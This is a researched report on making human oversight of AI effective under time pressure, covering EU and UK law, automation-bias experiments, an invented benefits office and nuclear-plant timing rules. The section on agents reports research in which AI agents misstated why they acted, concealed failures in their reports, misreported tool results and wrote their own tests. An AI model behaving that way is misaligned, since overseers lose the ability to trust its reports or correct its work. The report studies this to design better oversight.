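# Human Oversight of AI Under Time Pressure: What Makes the Person in the Loop Competent

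## What the person in the loop is for, and what the law asks of them

Human oversight of AI means giving a person, the overseer, the job of checking, approving, correcting or stopping what an AI system does. Overseers include a radiologist who confirms or rejects what a program has marked on a scan, a caseworker who signs off automated decisions about benefits, and an engineer who watches a software agent at work and can halt it. Legislators turn to overseers because technical safeguards leave some risk. From December 2027 the European Union will require them for AI systems it classes as high-risk, and data protection law already treats a decision differently depending on whether a person took a real part in it.

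Appointing an overseer is easier than giving them the means to prevent errors. Someone who has a few seconds for each decision, or whose screen leaves out the one fact that would expose a mistake, takes the blame for errors they cannot prevent. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) warns that such badly designed oversight creates an illusion of human control. The paper's framework grew out of a 2025 seminar that brought together computer science, psychology, philosophy and law. It defines oversight as a deliberate arrangement in which somebody assigns the role, trains the person who fills it and gives them a place in the organisation. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm from the system less likely or less severe.

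### In the loop and on the loop

With a human in the loop, an output takes effect only after a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. People often use "in the loop" for both, which obscures the difference in what happens when the overseer does nothing. If a caseworker in the loop steps away for an hour, the queue grows and no decisions go out, whereas a system with a controller on the loop keeps acting, and its actions take effect unchecked while the controller is away.

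Time pressure therefore has a different source in each role. In the loop, it comes from the backlog, which tempts people to approve faster. On the loop, the process itself sets the deadline, through a patient's blood sugar or the distance between two aircraft, for example, and managers can't extend it.

### Three jobs an overseer can have

Organisations that promise human oversight typically don't specify what the human is supposed to do. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three jobs, each more demanding than the last.

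The least demanding role is handover, where a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. Even this is demanding, because someone who takes the wheel of a self-driving car, for example, has to know where the car is and what is around it before they can steer.

In error detection, the system keeps running while the overseer looks for wrong outputs and decides whether to override them. Success depends on whether the error is detectable at all, whether this particular overseer can recognise it, and whether the available remedy works.

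The most ambitious job is synergy, where person and machine together do better than either would alone. The overseer must step in when outputs are wrong and leave correct ones alone. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer stops or corrects. This measure isn't enough by itself, because a reviewer who rejects everything has a catch rate of 100% but has in effect switched the system off. The second measure is therefore the false override rate, the share of correct outputs that the overseer rejects or changes.

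Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into at least three layers, with examples from medicine. In the real-time layer, a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report on one patient. In the systemic layer, a designer looks at results across many cases, notices that the model's performance has changed over time (drift), and retrains it. In the compliance layer, a hospital's compliance officer orders retraining based on patients' reports. One person can hold several of these roles, and people in one layer can pass a problem to another. For example, a radiologist who keeps seeing the same false alarm can override each instance and also report the pattern. Time pressure is greatest in the real-time layer, where the overseer has to act before a single output does harm.

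### The competence condition

An overseer provides real control only if they can recognise a wrong output, decide what to do and act on it before harm is done. This is the competence condition, and it has five parts:

- Evidence: something the overseer can see distinguishes a wrong output from a right one.
- Time: the time available is at least as long as the time required.
- Attention: the overseer is looking, and is still looking at the end of the shift.
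- Skill: the overseer knows the work and the system well enough to read the evidence and carry out the remedy.
- Authority: the overseer may reject the output or stop the system, and pays no price for having done so.

Time available runs from the first sign that something is wrong to the last moment when acting can still prevent the harm. Time required is how long a trained person needs to notice, diagnose, decide and act.

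Having one of these parts does not make up for lacking another. A senior doctor with an hour to spare cannot catch an error that leaves no trace in the file. A reviewer who spots an error at once cannot help the patient if the supervisor who must press "reject" is in a meeting.

An earlier paper, *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024), classifies the requirements for oversight differently, and Gaube and colleagues build on them. Some are epistemic, meaning the overseer has to know what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what an intervention would achieve. Others are causal, meaning the overseer needs the opportunity, ability and resources to stop, override or modify the system. Evidence and attention belong with the epistemic requirements, and authority with the causal ones. Skill belongs with both, because a person needs it to read the evidence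 and to carry out the remedy. The time available limits how far the overseer can meet any of these requirements.

Gaube and colleagues break the requirements down further. They treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which the overseer gathers cues until they have enough evidence to justify stepping in. Monitoring succeeds if the cues are available and the overseer notices them and interprets them correctly. Intervention requires a capable person and a feasible remedy. Capability includes permission and expertise, but also willingness, since a person with full permission may still hold back. Feasibility depends on effort, cost and urgency.

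Their scheme has no separate heading for time. It appears instead as the delay between a cue and the failure it signals, as a display too brief to read, and as part of the effort a remedy takes. Time should be treated separately because a manager can estimate it before hiring anybody, and no amount of skill or goodwill will make up for having too little of it.

Two more terms concern attention. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite contrary evidence, or to miss a problem because the system did not report it. Complacency is checking an automated system less often than its risk of failure warrants. Both problems predate AI. The legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) note in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that researchers have long documented automation bias in settings such as aviation.

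### The EU AI Act

The oversight rules in the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, apply only to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a product regulated under the laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one. It can also be high-risk because of its use, under Annex III, which covers fields such as education, credit scoring and public services. According to Laux and Ruschemeier, the Commission has estimated that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk. The Act places duties on both the provider, who develops the system, and the deployer, who uses it.

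The European Commission's *Article 14* page carries the official wording as it stood on 27 July 2026. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, and the text mentions human-machine interface tools as part of that design. Oversight measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and its context of use. The provider can build them into the system, or identify them for the deployer to put in place. Paragraph 4 then lists what the overseer must be in a position to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

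- (a) understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so as to detect and deal with anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
- (b) remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output, which the text names as automation bias;
- (c) interpret the output correctly, with whatever interpretation tools are available;
- (d) decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
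- (e) intervene in the operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings the system to a halt in a safe state.

The list covers four of the five parts of the competence condition to some degree. Points (a) and (c) concern evidence and skill, (b) concerns attention, and (d) and (e) concern authority and the means to use it. No point covers time, so a provider could meet them all with a system that shows the person a new case every ten seconds, unless a court or regulator reads a time requirement into the word "effectively".

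Article 14(5) adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification systems, which recognise people at a distance, for example by their faces. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Much of the demand for such systems probably comes from these fields, so the exception could exempt much of their use.

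The word "separately" also matters more than it seems to. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring process with two designated overseers, they found a risk that responsibility would diffuse between the two. If each assumes that the other has checked properly, they may be less effective together than one careful reviewer.

Paragraph 2 of *Article 26*, as published on the European Commission's site, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Only "support" could be read to include enough hours and enough colleagues. Paragraph 3 counts against that reading because it preserves deployers' freedom to organise their own resources and activities when they implement the provider's oversight measures. Deployers must also monitor the system in operation. If they have reason to think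 that using it as instructed presents a risk as the Act defines it, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities.

None of this is legally binding yet. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the dates because technical standards and national supervisory structures were running late.

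| Systems | Articles 14 and 26 apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| Products under Annex I | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |
| Systems for public authorities, already in use before those dates | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The high-risk rules apply to other systems already on the market before the relevant date only if someone significantly changes their design. For machinery, the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the EU's machinery legislation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The Commission must also issue guidelines on how Articles 14 and 26 work in practice.

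The same regulation softened Article 4, the AI literacy duty on providers and deployers of all AI systems, not only high-risk ones. They previously had to "take measures to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff (quoted in Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 4 AI literacy deployer obligations 2026*). They must now take measures to support the development of that literacy, and a new sentence clarifies that they need not guarantee any specific level in any individual. In the recitals, the regulation's explanatory preamble, legislators cite the burden on smaller companies.

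The online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* overstates the change when it describes it as one from a duty of result to a duty of effort, because the earlier wording, "to their best extent", already required only effort. The change removed the "sufficient" level against which a regulator might have measured that effort. For overseers of high-risk systems the loss should be temporary, because Article 26(2) will require actual competence and training. Until December 2027, though, the softened Article 4 is the only one of these three provisions in force.

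### "Meaningful" involvement in data protection law

By contrast, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" where the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, decisions that legislation authorises with suitable safeguards, and decisions made with consent from the people affected. An organisation can add a human reviewer to stay outside the rule altogether, but the right would be worthless if the reviewer approved decisions without examining them, so the dispute is about how much the reviewer has to do.

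Laux and Ruschemeier find it unclear how much human involvement EU law requires, and consider it almost impossible for an outsider to prove that a human really made a given decision. They do, however, draw a strict test from the EU Court of Justice's judgment on SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The court asked whether the final decision, in that case whether to grant a loan, rested decisively on a score that a computer had already produced. If so, the decision counts as automated, even if the person responsible had the power, formally and in substance, to decide otherwise. They argue that an organisation could therefore comply fully with Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act, with overseers fully aware of automation bias, and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR. The AI Act's duties concern how providers and deployers set up oversight, whereas the court looked at what determined the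 outcome.

The United Kingdom put the word "meaningful" into statute with section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, which replaces Article 22 of the UK GDPR and has been fully in force since 5 February 2026. A decision is now "based solely on automated processing" if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Whoever applies the test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Parliament did not define the phrase further, but ministers may declare by regulation, subject to Parliament's approval, that particular kinds of case do or do not involve a person meaningfully.

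The same section sets a different test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process includes no "opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". An overseer who could have intervened but never looked would be enough to keep a decision out of that category. "Meaningful" in the general rule must therefore require more than the chance to object, or there would have been little point in drafting two tests.

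The UK reform also lets organisations take most significant decisions without meaningful human involvement, provided that they tell the person affected, let them make representations, give them human intervention if they ask for it and allow them to contest the result. Tighter restrictions remain mainly for decisions that use special categories of data, such as health data. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, objected in its *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee* that this takes away an existing right for all other decisions.

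In the UK, human review before a decision can keep it from counting as solely automated, and review afterwards can be one of the safeguards for a decision that does count. LOTI and Shoosmiths make this point for public bodies in *Humans in the lead* (2026), and write that review in either case should be timely, competent and more than a token gesture. The AI Act leaves out timeliness, and in the UK it appears in this advice but not in the statute.

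Organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently, according to evidence cited in the *ADM impact assessment* (2026) by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. The assessment accompanies draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), on which the ICO consulted between 31 March and 29 May 2026. The clearest example is recruitment, where many employers told the ICO that their software merely supported human decisions. The evidence suggested that often no person was meaningfully involved and the tools were in effect making the decisions, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*. A statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions is also due, and the law firm Burges Salmon expected it before the end of 2026 (*Automated decision making*, 2026).

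### Is it enough to warn people about automation bias?

Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, to Laux and Ruschemeier's knowledge. Paragraph 4(b) requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, but their main objection is that awareness does not remove the causes of the bias.

Psychologists trace automation bias to tiredness, conscientiousness, training, accountability for decisions, the way the interface presents information, workload and task complexity. The provider controls only a few of these, mainly through the system's design and instructions. The deployer controls workload, training and the working environment. Yet the explicit duty to address automation bias falls on the provider, even though the bias occurs in the deployer's office. The cheapest way for a provider to comply is to add a paragraph to the manual, and Laux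 and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will read the duty as requiring only that.

They see problems even where the warning works. A provider anxious to comply might design the system to make overseers doubt its outputs, so that they reject too many good ones. Those errors would harm the deployer and the people whose cases the overseer wrongly changed. People already show a contrary tendency, called algorithm aversion, in which they trust an algorithm less than a human even after seeing that the algorithm is more accurate. How the two tendencies interact is unknown.

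Enforcement is harder still, because awareness is a state of mind and proving bias usually takes many decisions, not one. Experiments that re-create the working conditions would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could, for example, check the time stamps on decisions for signs that the overseer wasn't reading. Often there is also no agreed right answer to compare a decision with. In a hiring example they borrow, a system invites four of ten men and three of ten women to interview. The women's selection rate is 75% of the men's, which is below the provider's own 80% threshold, but a reasonable overseer might still judge the process fair.

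Another gap is that Article 6(3) lets a provider judge for itself that a system in an Annex III field is not high-risk, in which case Article 14 does not apply. One possible reason is that the system is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. If reviewers rely on the system anyway, that reason no longer holds, but the system was never required to meet Article 14.

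Article 14 requires effective oversight, and Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a provider must do more than issue a warning to meet that requirement. They say the requirement is meaningless if nobody checks whether a measure works. On their reading, if awareness of automation bias isn't enough, providers and deployers must adopt proportionate, evidence-backed measures that reduce it. They also want the Act's technical standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI, so that the duty is updated as the research advances. Such a standard might include a checklist of causes and remedies that psychologists have verified.

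The wording of Article 14 supports them on design. Paragraph 1 covers interface tools and paragraph 3 covers measures built into the system, so a provider whose screen encourages blind approval has a problem under both, whatever its manual contains. The objection is stronger on context. To regulate workload, a regulator would have to rely on "effectively" in Article 14 and "necessary support" in Article 26(2), despite the deployer's express freedom to organise its own resources. Laux and Ruschemeier make a version of this argument, which is plausible but remains an interpretation of duties that do not yet apply. An organisation that sets up an oversight post now should assume that a notice about automation bias will not protect the public or, in the long run, the organisation itself.

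### An invented case: the benefits office

In this invented case, a benefits office uses an AI system to look for people who should no longer receive a payment. Each working day the system recommends 1,200 suspensions, and 5% of these are wrong. Ten reviewers each have six hours a day to check the recommendations. A suspension takes effect only when a reviewer approves it.

The reviewers are therefore in the loop, and their job is to catch errors. Of the 1,200 recommendations they see each day, 60 would stop a payment to someone entitled to it. A catch rate of 75% would spare 45 of those people and leave 15 without their payment. A false override rate of 2% on the 1,140 correct recommendations would let about 23 payments continue that should have stopped. A reviewer who approved everything without reading it would be correct 95% of the time, so a manager who looked only at overall accuracy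 might think the reviewer was doing well.

If the office is in the EU and its system counts as high-risk under Annex III, Articles 14 and 26 will apply from 2 December 2027 if the system is new. If the system is already running by then, the office has until 2 August 2030 to comply, or less time if the design changes significantly. Data protection law already applies, and if the reviewers approve whatever arrives, a claimant could argue that the computer suspended the payment and that the person who clicked "approve" made no difference.

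Each reviewer has 360 minutes a day to check 120 files and find the ones that are wrong, which number about six. That is three minutes per file, with no extra time for a file that needs a phone call.

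## Deciding which errors a person could catch

Before an organisation appoints overseers, it should list the ways its system can be wrong. "The AI might make a mistake" is too vague to plan around, because some mistakes are plain from the file and others would escape the best reviewer in the country. For each type of error, whoever designs the post should ask:

- What evidence would show that the output is wrong?
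- Can the overseer get that evidence without relying on the system?
- Is checking the output easier than doing the task afresh?

Reviewers need evidence independent of the system, because a reviewer who sees only the system's own summary can tell whether it is coherent but not whether it is true. Whether human review makes economic sense depends on how much effort checking takes. Checking a completed sudoku takes a minute, while solving one may take half an hour. But to check a summary of a 200-page file, the reviewer has to read the file. When checking takes as long as the task, the organisation saves time only if reviewers skip some of the checking.

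### Three errors in the benefits office

Suppose the invented benefits office studies its past mistakes and finds that, of the 60 wrong recommendations it receives each day, 45 are cases of mistaken identity in which the system has attached a namesake's new job to the claimant. The other 15 rely on outdated income records, such as one listing a job the claimant has since lost. Staff also suspect that the system treats some groups more harshly than others.

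| Error | What would show it | Does the reviewer have it independently? | Is checking easier than starting afresh? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong identity match | Dates of birth or addresses that differ | Yes, if the file contains both original records | Yes, comparing two records is quicker than searching for a match |
| Outdated income record | The claimant's current income | Only after a phone call | No, the call is most of the work |
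| Bias across groups | Suspension and error rates for each group | No | No single file can settle it |

The identity check depends on what is in the file. If the screen shows only "match confidence: 97%", the reviewer has nothing to compare.

A file with a wrong income record looks exactly like one with a correct record, so reviewers could find the 15 errors of this kind only by calling everyone whose suspension rests on an income record. Without calls, they can catch at most 45 of the 60 errors, or 75%, however carefully they read the files.

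Bias is even harder to catch. Suppose 900 of the daily recommendations concern citizens and 36 of those are wrong, while 300 concern foreign nationals and 24 of those are wrong. The error rate is 4% for citizens and 8% for foreign nationals. A reviewer with a tenth of the files would see three or four wrong recommendations about citizens each day and two or three about foreign nationals, and might conclude that citizens were treated worse. Over 20 working days, the office as a whole would have 720 errors in 18,000 recommendations about citizens and 480 in 6,000 about foreign nationals, which makes the difference clear.

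The system could also be biased without making a single wrong recommendation. If it examines foreign nationals more closely, every suspension might be justified while citizens in the same position keep their payments. Reviewers would never find out, because they see only the people the system has picked.

### When the overseer knows something the system doesn't

Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, often used independent evidence to overrule a faulty tool. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines the county's hotline, where call workers decide whether a report of possible abuse or neglect needs investigation. Starting in August 2016, a statistical tool gave them a risk score from 1 to 20 based on administrative records. In the highest-risk cases, workers needed a supervisor's approval to decide against an investigation.

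A technical fault then gave the tool some wrong inputs, often zeros in place of real values. Most scores stayed close to their correct values, but some were far off. The researchers recalculated the scores and compared them with those the workers had seen.

Workers were good at spotting scores that were too low. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% of the underestimated cases for investigation, compared with around 30% of the others. The investigations supported their judgement. Of the cases they sent, child-welfare services took on more than half of those that had been underestimated, but only 15% of the others.

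Workers were less good at resisting scores that were too high. They sent on 66% of all the cases the tool flagged as highest-risk, and still 57% of those it flagged by mistake. Some of those families may have needed a visit anyway, since even the corrected score was only an estimate.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers heard the calls themselves and could look up the original records, where the information was correct. The workers had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The study was retrospective, so it can't separate these causes. People hired after the tool arrived might do worse. The workers also seem to have corrected individual cases without recognising the fault behind them. The tool displayed none of its inputs. Displaying them might have exposed the fault, or might have discouraged workers from opening the original records.

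In an experiment reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), radiologists performed better when they had contextual information that the AI lacked, but AI predictions did not improve their performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as statistically independent of what they already knew.

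### Errors that people can see and still leave alone

An overseer who has the evidence may still not act on it. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to review a student's work that already had a mark of 5 out of 10. A list showed which of the student's five answers were correct, so the right mark was easy to work out. For some teachers the right mark was 8, so the 5 was too harsh, and for others it was 2, so the 5 was too lenient. The researchers also told some teachers, chosen at random, that the mark came from a colleague, and told the rest that it came from an AI system.

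They then measured how far each teacher's own mark was from the correct one. With harsh marks, the average distance was about 1.4 points when the label named a colleague and 1.6 when it named an AI. After adjusting for differences between teachers, the researchers estimated that the AI label increased the distance by 0.3 points, or 22%. With lenient marks, the label made no statistically significant difference, but teachers ended up 1.8 to 1.9 points from the correct mark, further away than with harsh marks.

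The AI label had a clear effect on harsh marks among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or were confident with technology, but not among their older, less educated or less confident colleagues. The estimates for some of these groups overlap, so the evidence that they differ is weak, but it is still a reason not to assume that the most technically confident employee will make the best overseer.

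The reason the label mattered is less certain. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* quotes Megalokonomou's explanation that people read strictness as competence. The paper's statistical analysis is consistent with this, but the researchers asked teachers for their opinions only after the grading. On average, teachers also rated the AI as less able than the human colleague, even when its mark was harsh.

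A wrongful suspension is more like a mark that is too harsh than one that is too lenient, so the benefits office shouldn't assume that its reviewers will catch all 45 identity errors just because the files reveal them. The teachers also had a checklist with the answer on it, whereas a reviewer has three minutes and a file that may be ambiguous.

### Does adding a person improve the result?

To find out whether an overseer helps overall, researchers have to compare the person and AI working together with each of them working alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that allowed both comparisons and measured differences in performance in standard deviations, using Hedges' *g*.

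People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). When people outperformed the AI, the combination did better than both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI outperformed people, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54).

Two tasks from one of the experiments illustrate the difference:

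| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, much as a reviewer does.

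The average can vary between groups of studies. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the studies from 2022–23 showed no overall effect in either direction. A re-analysis of the same body of research, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), found that most studies had overlooked ways to help participants learn, such as telling them whether their decisions were right. Studies that gave such feedback tended to have better results, though the evidence is tentative.

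Experiments with generative AI have produced similar results. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse these experiments, and had covered 420 papers by October 2026. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the much smaller set of experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (*g* = −0.35). Results were better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, although this comparison was exploratory and may reflect other differences between the experiments. Agarwal and colleagues similarly concluded that, unless radiologists can correct their mistakes in using AI predictions, it is best to give most cases to either a radiologist or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist assisted by AI.

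These studies measure average performance, and an overseer who lowers the average slightly may still be worthwhile if they prevent a rare disaster. But the studies are evidence against asking reviewers for a general second opinion. In the benefits office, 95% of recommendations are correct, and a reviewer who overrules them on instinct will probably do more harm than good. The office could instead ask reviewers to compare the two identity records, a task at which they have an advantage, and reject the recommendation if the records belong to different people.

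### Looking for bias across many cases

Reviewers can't see group bias in a single file, and they have their own preferences. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose one applicant for a job or loan from each of 12 pairs. Some participants worked without AI, some with a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and some with a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans.

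Gaudeul and colleagues told participants that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate. Participants still followed it as often as others followed the fair AI, though neither group followed the advice very closely. Participants favoured women when they had no AI, showed no gender preference with the fair AI, and discriminated against women with the generic AI. In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. The researchers recommend regularly monitoring AI-assisted decisions for bias and giving overseers clearer rules on when to override the AI.

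Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs such checks on a model that looks for possible fraud in requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, a state benefit. Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that in February 2024 the department's analysts found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, both in whom the model referred to staff and in the outcomes. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports that a later assessment again found the model more likely to refer non-UK nationals than UK nationals. Unequal referral rates don't prove unfair treatment, because the groups may differ in how often their requests are fraudulent, so analysts also need to know how the referred cases turned out.

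The DWP also deliberately withholds information from its reviewers. According to its *Universal Credit Advances Model*, staff receive a mix of high-risk requests and control cases, and they don't see a risk rating or learn that the model made the referral. This prevents reviewers from deferring to the rating, and analysts could compare the model's choices with the control cases.

Outsiders can check for bias only if the organisation releases the figures. In October 2026, a member of parliament asked the DWP how many claims AI had referred for investigation, and what the referral and outcome rates were by protected characteristic. The department replied that it does not use AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation, and gave no rates (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). A month later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that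 the department was testing a model to choose claims for review, and that the department had said staff would make all the decisions.

### An agent's account of its own work

Overseers have especially little independent evidence when the AI is an agent, a program that plans and carries out many steps by itself. The agent may ask for permission with a short description of what it is about to do, and busy overseers may read nothing else.

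An agent's description of an action can contain the same mistake as the action. Suppose an agent mistakes a folder of customer records for temporary files and asks for permission to "delete temporary files". The request sounds harmless, so the overseer approves it. It accurately reflects the agent's plan, but the plan is wrong, and only the list of files would reveal the mistake.

An agent's account can also misrepresent what it did. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which agents gave reasons that did not reflect what had driven their actions, or wrote reports that concealed failures. Agents can also misreport the results of the software tools they use, and the error then carries over into later steps. Even experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do and assume that code is correct if it passes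 its tests. Passing is weaker evidence of correctness when the agent also wrote the tests.

An overseer can still use an agent's account to decide where to look, but should base approval on records the agent did not write, such as the exact command, the list of files it would change, or a log that another program keeps. Mitchell and colleagues argue that a human in the loop is a meaningful solution only if they can independently see what is happening in the loop.

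### Case by case, live or in aggregate

Once an organisation has its list of errors, it can choose the form of oversight that suits each one.

Having a human in the loop to approve each case suits errors that show up in a single output, provided that the overseer has independent evidence and can check the output with less effort than doing the task would take. It is most valuable when an error's harm is hard to undo. In the benefits office, it suits the identity errors.

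Live monitoring, with a human on the loop, suits errors that develop while the system runs and give some warning before the worst of the harm. If a corrupted data file caused the benefits system to recommend 5,000 suspensions in one morning, a supervisor watching the total could pause the system without opening a case file. The supervisor would miss a single case of mistaken identity because it would barely change the total.

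Aggregate review, which examines the results of many cases together, is suited to finding bias, gradual loss of accuracy and recurring faults. Gaube and colleagues likewise assign monitoring fairness between groups to oversight that takes place over days or weeks. By then the system has already harmed some people, so reviewers need the power to change it and reopen old cases. They also need to know which decisions were wrong. Successful appeals are a biased source of this information because many people never appeal, so the office should also investigate a random sample of cases in full.

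The outdated income records don't fit neatly into any of these. Aggregate review could reveal how common the problem is, but it wouldn't restore this week's payments. The office could have the system prompt claimants to confirm their income before it recommends a suspension. Otherwise reviewers must make the phone calls, and whether they have time to depends on how many files rely on an income record and how long each call takes.

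## Working out whether there is enough time

When a nuclear plant's owner wants to count a human action as a safeguard, such as an operator opening a valve by hand after a pipe breaks, the owner must show regulators that the operator would finish before damage occurs. The same method works for any overseer. It means estimating the time available and the time required separately, then checking that enough time is left over to cover mistakes in either estimate.

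The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) tells its inspectors how to assess claims that people have enough time to act in *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024). Engineers find the time available by modelling the fault and the plant's response to it. The plant's owner finds the time required by analysing the task step by step, running it in a simulator or watching people do it.

Different things slow down noticing, diagnosing, deciding and acting. A loud alarm helps a person notice a problem sooner, but it doesn't help them diagnose it if a dozen faults set off the same alarm. Acting can include finding a key, walking to another building and checking that the remedy worked, so an estimate that covers only the press of a button can leave out most of the time needed.

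### The 30-minute rule

ONR expects safety systems to start automatically for any fault that develops quickly, typically in less than 30 minutes. Once a safety system has started, the plant should need no human action for about 30 minutes.

Suppose an alarm sounds at 12:00, and the plant will be damaged unless a pump is running by 12:50. The operators need 12 minutes to notice, diagnose and plan, and 10 minutes to start the pump, so they would probably finish at 12:22. But safety analysts can't assume that the operators begin acting before 12:30, so the analysts have to put the finish at 12:40, with 10 minutes to spare. If the pump had to be running by 12:35, the operators would probably still start it in time, but the analysts couldn't count on that, and the owner would normally have to automate the pump. The 30 minutes is a minimum, so if the operators needed 40 minutes to work out what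 was wrong, the analysts would have to allow 40.

ONR's rule is meant to make designers build automatic systems large enough to protect the plant unaided for a while. ONR did not base the figure on measurements of how long operators take, which varies with the event and the plant. The rule rests on the premise that operators are most likely to make mistakes just after something goes wrong, when they are stressed and facing many alarms without yet understanding the situation. A hurried operator can also do harm by switching off a system that is working correctly, so ONR expects designs to prevent that.

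Regulators differ on when to start counting the operator's time. ONR counts from when the operator receives the signal, while the association of western European nuclear regulators counts from the event. If the alarm sounds five minutes after the fault, the operator has 30 minutes under ONR's rule and 25 under the European one. The International Atomic Energy Agency gives 30 minutes as an example for actions in the control room and 60 for actions elsewhere in the plant.

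The rule has several exceptions:

- Operators may start a safety system early, or try to restore one that has failed.
- The owner of an existing plant may rely on earlier action if automation isn't reasonably practicable. The alarm must then be unmistakable and the action simple, and the operators must practise it regularly and be able to see whether it worked.
- Owners of simpler facilities may argue that the rule adds little.
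- The rule doesn't cover severe accidents, which go beyond what the plant was designed for, or probabilistic risk studies, which use realistic timings.

ONR gives a crane driver as an example of a justified exception. The driver is already controlling the load, only a few things can go wrong, each is obvious, and the right response is always to stop. An overseer of AI who has one clear signal and one stop button is in a similar position and might need only seconds. An overseer who has to work out which of 50 outputs is wrong is more like the operator in the control room. The reasoning behind the 30-minute rule, that people need the most time when a problem is new to them, also applies in an office or a hospital, although these comparisons don't show that 30 minutes is the right figure there.

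### Feasible and reliable actions

In 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama damaged cables for both safety equipment and its backup. US rules later required plants to separate safety equipment from its backup or put fire barriers between them. Some plants instead planned to send operators to work valves and breakers by hand. In 2007, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (NUREG-1852), a guide to help its staff judge these plans.

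An action is feasible if someone can complete it in the time available. It is reliable if different crews can do so under varying conditions with a high success rate. If a crew succeeds in one attempt out of three, the action is feasible but not reliable enough to depend on.

To show feasibility, the plant runs a timed demonstration with a randomly chosen crew. The crew mustn't be the most recently trained or have had a chance to prepare. The shift is at minimum staffing, and tools stay in their usual places. If a real fire would require breathing apparatus, the crew should put it on. The clock runs from the first sign of fire until the crew has confirmed that the action worked. People assigned to these actions can't also belong to the fire brigade, because they would have to do both jobs at once in a fire.

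A demonstration still leaves out the smoke and fear of a real fire, and the radio probably works. The crew on duty during a real fire may also be slower than the one that took part. The NRC therefore wants extra time on top of the demonstrated time before it treats an action as reliable.

In 2004 it asked six specialists, in fields such as plant inspection, fire risk and human factors, how much extra time would be enough. They worked through examples step by step. One example assumed that two operators had taken 24 minutes in a demonstration to go to separate rooms and protect a cooling system. Their estimates for a real fire ranged from 28 to 46 minutes. The specialists eventually agreed that the time available should be at least twice the demonstrated time.

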